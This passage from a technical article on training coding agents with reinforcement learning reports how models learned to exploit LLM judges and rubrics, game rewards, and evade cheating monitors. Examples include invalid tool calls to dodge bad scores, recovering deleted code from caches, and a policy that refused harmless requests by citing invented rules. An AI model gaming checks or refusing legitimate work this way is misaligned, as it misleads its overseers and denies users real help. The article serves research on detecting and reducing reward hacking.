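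*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained agents to do household tasks in a text game, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for predicting what they would see next. The bonus could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. But early in training, many groups contained no success, so the bonus supplied most of the difference between attempts and the division magnified it. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Even when Wang cut the bonus to a tenth of its size, success still fell to about 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did as well as agents trained without the bonus.

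The bonus in that experiment came from a rule, and the game is much simpler than software work. An LLM judge adds another problem, because small differences between its scores are often noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates. The limit rises as the rewards in a group get closer together. If their standard deviation is ten times smaller, all else equal, the limit on the mean squared error is a hundred times higher.

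Dividing the advantages can also change which behaviour training settles on. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards, such as win rates, that depend on the other attempts. In an experiment with a bonus for diverse answers, dividing shifted the predicted final mix of answers by up to 19 percentage points. Trained nine-billion-parameter models came within one point of the prediction. The paper uses undivided advantages for all its own methods.

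### The case for keeping the division

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, adjusting how far the policy moves on each question. For example, a task that the policy rarely solves produces little variation in reward, and the division makes its updates larger. But the analysis assumes that each question has one correct answer and that all others earn nothing. Rewards within a group then differ only when some answers succeed and others fail, so there are no minor lapses for the division to magnify.

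Nvidia's Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence against simply removing it. They trained a small model to call tools, giving it up to three points for a correct call and one for using the required format. The average results over five runs were:

| Algorithm | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
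| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness probably outweighed format. The division would have helped by magnifying differences in format when correctness scores were tied, which is the same effect Cursor wanted to avoid. Whether it helps depends on how much the developer cares about the smaller reward.

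GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, then applies the weights. The style lapse in the group of eight would still score −2.65 at first, but a weight of 0.1 would reduce that to −0.265 before a final scaling across the whole batch. Developers can control how much style matters overall, but the size of a deduction still has no effect when only one rollout loses points.

Developers who leave out the division have to put the rewards on sensible scales themselves. Cursor and Snowflake leave it out, and so does *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains an agent to write tests and only subtracts the group's average.

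### Penalties for effort

A reward based only on quality gives the agent no reason to stop working. Another hour of checking might raise the chance of success slightly, but users have to wait and pay for it. Cursor and Cognition both subtract a penalty for effort from the reward, but in different ways.

Cursor first combines six measures of effort into one number, $x$. These are the tokens the model spends on thinking, on tool calls and on its final message, the tokens that tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. Each has its own weight. The penalty is then

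$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ control how strongly the penalty curves. With $q = 0$ it is a straight line, $C(x) = x$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, values chosen here for illustration, it becomes $2(\sqrt{1+x} - 1)$.

| Effort | Penalty | Cost of five more units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 6.0 | 1.17 |
| 80 | 16.0 | 0.55 |

The penalty always rises with effort, but each extra unit of effort adds less to it than the one before. At effort level $x$, the penalty increases at a rate of $(1+kx)^{-q}$ per unit of effort. A developer would scale the penalty down before subtracting it from a test reward of 1, so that it doesn't outweigh success.

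The curve is meant to teach the model to answer easy requests quickly while letting it think longer about hard ones. Five needless tool calls are annoying when the user wants one line changed, but hardly noticeable in a task that takes hundreds. According to Cursor, the penalty also taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel. The number of turns is part of $x$, so the penalty is smaller for reading ten files in one turn than for reading them in ten.

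Cognition instead uses a linear cost penalty, to reflect what users pay. In the SWE-2 reward described earlier, $R = S - \lambda_e C$, cost $C$ reduces the reward for success $S$ at a rate $\lambda_e$ that depends on the effort level the user selects. If the rate per dollar is 0.10 at medium effort and 0.01 at maximum, a successful rollout that costs $2 earns 0.80 at medium and 0.98 at maximum. At these rates, an extra round of tests that costs $0.50 is worth running only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points at medium, or more than half a point at maximum. One model can therefore learn to work quickly at lower effort levels and more thoroughly at higher ones.

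Cognition sets each rate from the starting model's own trade-off between cost and success. If $S(C)$ is the success rate that the starting model reaches at cost $C$, the average reward is highest where

$$\frac{dS}{dC} = \lambda_e$$

Suppose another dollar at medium effort would raise success by ten percentage points. With a penalty of 0.10 per dollar, the extra success and cost cancel out, so the model gains nothing by working a little more or a little less. To earn more reward, it has to solve more tasks for the same money or the same tasks for less. If the penalty were much higher, the easiest way to earn more reward would be to skip useful work, and medium effort would drift towards low effort.

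This approach trains all the effort levels in one run. By contrast, the developers of Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 from, trained a separate model for each combination of subject and effort level and then merged them. On FrontierCode 1.1, SWE-2 averaged 53 steps per task at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at maximum. Its predecessor, SWE-1.7, averaged 127. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less. But SWE-2 also had a stronger starting model and three times as many training environments, so the penalty probably explains only part of the difference.

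Effort penalties can also teach a model to give up. If every attempt in a group fails, Cognition's formula gives the highest reward to the attempt that used the least effort, and the update reinforces it. Applying the penalty only to successful attempts would prevent this, but the model could then waste any amount of effort on tasks it cannot solve.

### One number for hundreds of actions

Combining tests, judge scores and penalties produces one number for the whole rollout. Cursor applied Composer 2's final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries it makes of its own work when the context fills up. This teaches the model to write useful summaries, because those appear more often in successful rollouts. A single reward is less effective at correcting rare mistakes with small consequences.

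Suppose a certain kind of bad tool call lowers the chance of success from 50% to 49%. The pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this effect is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between rollouts. Detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 rollouts with the mistake and 20,000 without, nearly as many as the 43,520 in the whole Snowflake run.

A behaviour checker can make the signal much clearer by subtracting reward whenever a particular mistake occurs. The penalty also discourages the good steps in the same rollout. This side effect slows learning, but it mostly cancels out over many groups because the same good steps also appear in rollouts without the mistake.

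*The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies penalties more locally, at the level of tokens. A monitor checks each rollout for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of tasks that the model solved while using a flagged shortcut was 28.6% without the monitor and 0.6% with it. The same monitor counted the shortcuts, so these figures exclude any it missed.

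### Composer 2.5's textual feedback

Cursor added written feedback for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to correct a mistake at the turn where it happens. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found", then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the task. The failed call has almost no effect on the final reward.

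To correct a bad tool call, the training system goes back to that turn and inserts a short hint listing the available tools into the context. It then calculates the probability the model would give each possible token with the hint in place. The model with the hint acts as the teacher, and the same model without it acts as the student.

Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 0.30 and a suitable one 0.60, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.90. The system adds a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and updates the student towards the teacher for that turn only. The model won't have the hint when people use it, so it has to learn to choose the right tool without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout.

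This feedback doesn't add another term to the reward, so it can't change which rollout in a group ranks highest, and dividing by the standard deviation can't magnify it. Developers still have to choose its weight relative to the rest of the training. They also need a way to find the faulty turn and write a useful hint. An error message makes this easy for a missing tool, but a confusing explanation probably needs an LLM judge, whose false alarms would then train the model to change explanations that were fine. The method also depends on the model doing better with the hint, because otherwise the teacher is no better than the model being trained.

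Cursor used textual feedback for several behaviours, including coding style and communication, but does not report its effect separately. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, close to Claude Opus 4.7 (64.8%) and GPT-5.5 (64.3%) at their highest settings. Cursor also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so these scores do not show how much the feedback contributed.

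## How agents learn to exploit the judge, and what reduces it

Every LLM judge makes *false acceptances*, meaning that it sometimes rewards bad work. Random ones largely cancel out, so the danger comes from flaws that the policy can trigger repeatedly. For example, a judge might accept any patch with a comment claiming that a maintainer has already approved it. Training reinforces this trick only if the policy sometimes writes such a comment and the judge then accepts the patch.

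### Which flaw the policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. Suppose a training step uses $N$ rollouts, the policy produces a certain pattern at rate $p$, and the judge falsely accepts it at rate $a$. The pattern's *exposure* is

$$E = N\,p\,a$$

which is the number of rollouts per step that should earn reward through it. With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of rollouts has an exposure of 0.7. A trick that fools the judge 40% of the time and appears in 4% of rollouts has an exposure of 4.1. The policy should learn the commoner trick first, although the judge resists it better.

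The tasks were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. An LLM judge compared each answer with the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate rule-based checker recorded whether each answer was correct. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 kinds of worthless response, including stray symbols, random characters, fake system messages, and bare claims that the answer is correct.

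Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore added examples of the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They made three starting policies this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples for one, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This let them separate the effect of how often the policy produced a pattern from the effect of how often the judge accepted it.

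Before training, they measured the judge's rate by submitting each pattern as the answer to 471 problems, and the policy's rate by sampling 4,000 responses. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often was exploited first in two. In five runs, the first exploited pattern ranked highest on neither rate. Exploitation also came sooner when exposure was higher, because the policy had earned between 234 and 804 rewards from a pattern before that pattern counted as exploited.

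A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

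### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easier problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times.

On a hard problem, few honest attempts earn anything, so an accepted exploit stands far above its group's average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses in a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

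$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response has an advantage of about 1.8 when the acceptance rate $q$ is 0.21, and about 0.7 when $q$ is 0.64. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Cursor does, would reduce the ratio between these advantages only slightly. They would be 0.79 and 0.36, so the advantage from a successful exploit would still be more than twice as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

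For training to reinforce an exploit, the exploit also has to score better than the policy's average response. If the judge accepts an exploit 40% of the time, training reinforces it on the hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of responses, and discourages it on the easy problems, where the judge accepts more than 40%.

The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result, but the reasoning should still apply to coding. In the Snowflake run described earlier, 35% of rollouts belonged to groups where every attempt failed the tests. If a judge scored such a group and wrongly passed one bad patch, the update would encourage only that patch. Developers also tend to make tasks harder as a model improves. Cursor selected and created harder tasks during the Composer 2.5 run because the model had begun to solve most of the existing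 ones. Harder tasks give the policy something to learn, but they also make any exploit more valuable.

### Auditing for exposure

A developer can measure exposure before starting a training run. For a coding judge, this would mean listing suspicious patterns, sampling rollouts from the starting policy to see how often each one occurs, and checking how often the judge accepts bad patches that contain it. Suppose a run uses 128 rollouts per update, 5% of them contain a comment claiming that the tests pass, and the judge accepts 40% of bad patches with such a comment. The exposure is 128 × 0.05 × 0.40, or about 2.6 rewarded rollouts per update. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation in the main mathematics runs, but this threshold may not hold for other models and tasks. Ranking the flaws by exposure is probably more useful than relying on the threshold, because it suggests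 which to fix first.

Fixing one flaw in a judge may only lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had exploited a different pattern in the original runs and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different one, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-acceptance rate alone did not predict it in any.

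Exposure also changes during training. In several runs, another pattern later overtook the first. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, the group's average reward rises to the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. An audit done before training therefore goes out of date, and developers would need to repeat it on later checkpoints.

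An audit also counts only the patterns that somebody thought to include. If a pattern occurs once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 4,000 will miss it about two thirds of the time, although the policy may still find it during a long training run. The experiment covered one small policy and one kind of mathematics problem, and the planted patterns made exploitation far more likely. Without them, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps. They cite related evidence from coding in *CATCH*, which trained models in environments with deliberate loopholes. There too, the initial rate of the behaviour and the difficulty of earning reward influenced when hacking emerged.

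### Judges that reason before scoring

A more careful judge might make fewer false acceptances. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study from Meta and Yale, tested whether judges that reason before answering are more reliable in training. The researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some by answering directly and others by reasoning first. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies to follow general instructions. During this training, gpt-oss-120b was a *held-out judge*, which measured the policies' progress but supplied no rewards.

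Before they were used in training, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered directly scored 87.8, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first scored 89.3.

In training, the policies exploited every judge that answered directly. Most eventually earned the top score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy did not help, and neither did rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b.

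With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to raise its scores by refusing harmless requests, citing an invented rule that forbade them, inserting a false end-of-answer marker, and adding a passage that praised the refusal. For example, it refused to write an essay on personal habits. All 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy.

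The high scores therefore did not reflect real quality. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect this strategy after its instructions were rewritten to target it.

The judges' training may explain this. The successful reasoning judges first learned to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. Without this stage, policies exploited the judges in the usual way, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b stayed low. Imitation may have taught the small judges the large model's weaknesses as well as its skill, so that a trick which worked on a small judge also worked on the large one. A held-out judge is more useful if it comes from a different model family than the training judge and neither has learned from the other. Even then, developers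 still need to read some of the output, as GPT-4.1's high scores show.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric makes the standards explicit, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) planted known biases in a judge, and a four-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit them. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a fixed format or praise for itself. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the policy began to optimise for the bonus at the expense of the task.

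The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in time. The table lists the six by *odds ratio*, which compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
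|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Blessings | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Fixed format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that often accompanied good answers were exploited earlier, probably because training reinforced them along with the good work. This comes from only six runs, but the same could happen with coding rewards. An agent may at first write detailed closing summaries alongside good patches, then come to use the summaries as an easier substitute for them.

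Exploiting the judge also made the model worse. Training without a planted bias raised its score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. The size of the bonus had little effect on how fast self-praise spread once the policy had started producing it.

A month earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) had studied rubrics without planted biases in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three held-out judges from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

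At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three held-out judges rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Under the stronger judge, it did not grow, staying between 15% and 28%. The stronger judge greatly reduced undeserved reward but did not eliminate it.

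Both judges made the same three kinds of mistakes, which were about equally common. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed it had made a point it never stated, or gave it credit for merely addressing the right general topic. Splitting criteria into separate parts is a simple remedy for the first kind. For example, a rubric for the Amaranth task should have one criterion for renaming the class and another for keeping the old name working, because a judge may give full credit for a combined criterion when the patch does only one.

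Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. With the stronger training judge, held-out judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that did not see it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the model could raise its score by adding more. A coding rubric that rewards extra tests and error handling without penalising needless code could have the same effect. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses this problem by repairing faults in the rubrics before training.

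### Measuring progress with held-out judges

A held-out judge can show when training has stopped helping. The scores it gives should rise along with the training judge's, and a lasting fall while the reward keeps rising suggests exploitation. The trend is more informative than the gap between the two judges' scores, because one judge may be stricter. Since the held-out judge only occasionally grades a sample of answers, it can be a much more expensive model.

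Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no extra judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the held-out judges' scores. The training judge's score couldn't be used as a warning in this way, because it kept rising until the end of every run or close to it.

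Developers can also detect exploitation from training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training and looks for habits that have spread. It had access to the visible scores and the rubrics but was not told which bias the team had planted. Across the six exploited runs, the best version's estimate of when exploitation began was an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed exploitation in three of the six. The comparison included only exploited runs, so it does not measure how often the agent would falsely flag a healthy run.

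### Changing the rubric at every step

Another remedy is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this by removing a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step. The judge scores all rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Scale Labs presented the method in September 2026 as a one-line fix.

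If $m_k$ is 1 when criterion $k$ stays and 0 when it goes, the earlier rubric formula, with weights $w_k$ and results $s_k$, becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The Amaranth rubric has four criteria. Removing any one of them changes the one-line alias's score from 0.44 to 0.17, 0.38, 0.57 or 0.67, depending on which is removed, while a proper rename always scores 1. The reward therefore stays steady for a patch that is good in every respect but varies for one that relies on a few criteria.

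The mathematics is similar for advantages. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a rollout's result on criterion $k$ and its group's average. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance that this adds to the rollout's unscaled advantage is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

A lead of three points on a single criterion of weight 3 adds three times as much variance as a lead of one point on each of three criteria of weight 1, although the average advantage is the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of shortcuts that depend on one criterion, but they treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

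They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also scored the models with a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The table shows the held-out judge's scores on two benchmarks. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and task | Best without dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, about 30% dropped | Late, about 50% dropped |
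|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. But in every row, the best checkpoint without dropout beat the late results with it. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so a developer with a held-out judge would have done better to stop training at the peak. Dropout is more useful when that judge is unavailable or is run too rarely. It adds no judge calls and can be combined with early stopping.

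In a further test on medical questions, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria did at least as well as removing none, while removing 60% did slightly worse. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one can keep rewarding a shortcut after another is removed. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved the held-out scores further for all three models. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts produced lower scores than ordinary training. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the tasks involved code.

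### Does pairwise comparison protect the judge?

Pairwise judging avoids a drifting scale, and the judge might detect an exploit more easily when an honest attempt is beside it. But a bias present in every call still affects every comparison, and swapping the order of the patches does not remove it.

Suppose that when only one of two patches has a confident false explanation, a judge picks that patch 80% of the time, regardless of code quality. When both or neither have one, it picks at random. The table shows the expected win rates in a group of eight patches.

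| Rollouts with the false explanation | Their win rate | Win rate of the others | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

Rollouts with the false explanation always win more often, so training spreads it until every rollout in the group has it. The average win rate is always 0.50, so the training curve doesn't show this change. Once the whole group has the explanation, the bias no longer affects the advantages, but the comparisons don't push the policy back towards honest explanations either.

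The best direct evidence comes from experiments on general instructions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* repeated its experiment with win rates as the reward. A judge that answered directly agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs, and one that reasoned first agreed on 94.8%. The policy trained with the direct judge exploited it, and that policy's results against a fixed GPT-4o baseline fell when gpt-oss-120b made the comparison.

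Training with the reasoning judge again produced a policy with high scores and deceptive answers. It reached 86.2% on the hard-prompt part of Arena-Hard, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. Besides praising itself, the policy added invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. This trick exploits the pairwise comparison by making the competing answer look worse.

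No comparable experiment with coding agents appears to have been published. GAGAR, Xiaomi's method for ranking coding rollouts, comes closest, but its developers judged code quality with the same five criteria they used in training. Unlike the instruction-following policies, coding agents can also be checked with tests, which can reject a patch however highly the judge rates its explanation. Tests give less protection when they are loose, and none when every patch in the group passes. To detect exploitation of a pairwise judge, developers need a held-out judge that compares new patches with fixed references.

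### Exploits in Cursor's training

Cursor has described two exploits that its coding model, Composer, found while learning from real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a test with users, this training raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

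When training Composer, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. These calls earned no reward, but bad scores made its other responses to difficult requests less likely without affecting the invalid calls. This may be how the invalid calls became more common. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as negative examples.

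The other exploit was harder to remove because it involved asking questions, which users want when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a bad score by asking a question and editing nothing. The reward gave it no reason to stop asking. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward, because without that change the rate would have dropped steeply.

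Both exploits grew out of ordinary behaviour. Coding models make some invalid calls and ask some questions before they are rewarded for it, so the rate that Lyu and colleagues call $p$ was probably high from the start. Cursor does not report whether an LLM judge helped score these interactions, so they are examples of a flawed reward but not necessarily of an exploited judge.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people who need working code will complain. But if the system counts every accepted patch as approval, a user who accepts one without reading it sends the same signal as a user who has checked it carefully.

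Cursor found further exploits in artificial tasks while training Composer 2.5. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the tests. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor detected these cases with monitoring agents. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

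A sudden improvement on a single measure can also be a sign that the model is exploiting it. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had found reference solutions in the project history. Poolside removed the history and continued to review samples afterwards.

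### Hardening the scoring

Once developers find an exploit, they can penalise it or change the scoring so that it no longer increases the reward. If they penalise it, the policy may learn to hide it. Changing the scoring works best if developers find the flaws before the policy learns to exploit them.

Coding agents themselves are a good source of examples of wrong patches that pass tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place. In a Django task, 25 wrong patches had passed because the original test tried only one type of password.

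Cognition repeats this kind of work during development. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) mentions a step that hardens tasks against reward hacking. For SWE-2, Cognition repeatedly strengthened its verifiers using earlier checkpoints of the same model. It has not published the details or measured the effect separately, but the exposure results suggest why checkpoints would be useful. They behave much like the policy in training, so they are likely to find the flaws it would find next. An outside model asked to write bad patches may find flaws that the policy would never reach and miss the ones it often triggers.

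One round of hardening is unlikely to be enough, because the policy keeps changing and may exploit another flaw after developers fix the first, as it did in the mathematics experiment. Developers also need to test the stricter rules on good patches, because a verifier that rejects every known exploit may also reject unusual but correct solutions.

The newest models from some developers cheat less often in tests. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Several other models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates above 10%. Because these figures describe finished models, they do not show which changes in training lowered the rates. Gray Swan also warns that even a low rate can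 lead to frequent dishonest actions, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day.

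## What happens when cheating is penalised

Developers cannot close every loophole before training starts, so they also use behaviour checkers to penalise cheating when it occurs. Even cheating on harmless practice tasks can lead to misbehaviour elsewhere, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users or attempting sabotage.

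Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated an earlier experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Their coding tasks had three built-in ways to make a failing solution pass. In one version, the prompt described these cheats and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them anyway. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the cheats, and only two of the four then learned to cheat.

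Misbehaviour other than cheating varied greatly between models and tests. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of the trials of one test, but its average rate of misbehaviour across six tests was 12.8%, and some other models hardly changed. In two models, the artificial documents raised the rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so learning to cheat was not the only cause. The risk that cheating will lead to other misbehaviour is a reason to stop it early, but the size of that risk is uncertain.

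### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a cheating rollout always earns the task reward $R$, while an honest one succeeds with probability $s$. The checker flags a share $d$ of cheating rollouts and a share $f$ of honest ones, and each flag costs $\lambda$. Cheating then earns $R - \lambda d$ on average and honest work earns $sR - \lambda f$, so training favours honest work if

$$\lambda(d - f) > R(1 - s)$$

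This is the earlier condition for penalising a habit, where the habit's benefit is $R(1-s)$. The table shows the smallest penalty that deters cheating when the task reward is 1, honest attempts succeed 35% of the time and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Share of cheating detected | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 70% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.44 |
| 30% | 2.60 |

A fixed penalty of 1 deters cheating when the checker catches 90% of it, but not once the detection rate falls below 70%. Training can lower the detection rate because some cheating rollouts happen to look legitimate to the checker. These rollouts earn the reward without the penalty, so the next update makes them more common. This is *evasion*, a change learned in training that lowers a checker's detection rate while the unwanted behaviour continues.

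The condition therefore has to hold for every form of cheating the policy might find, not just on average. If the checker catches 90% of all cheating but only 20% of one form, the average reward for that form is 0.80 at a penalty of 1, compared with 0.30 for honest work.

### Training against a judge and a probe

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the effect of penalising cheating. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 992 medium and hard programming problems. A correct solution earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. The environment had a known loophole that let a solution replace the function that ran its tests. The researchers did not prompt the model to cheat or show it examples of cheating.

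Each experiment consisted of ten runs, with the problems in a different order each time. Each run had 400 steps, and in each step the model attempted 16 problems 16 times each. A run counted as hacked if successful cheats outnumbered correct solutions, or if the share of correct answers fell below half of the starting model's. Without a checker, all ten runs were hacked.

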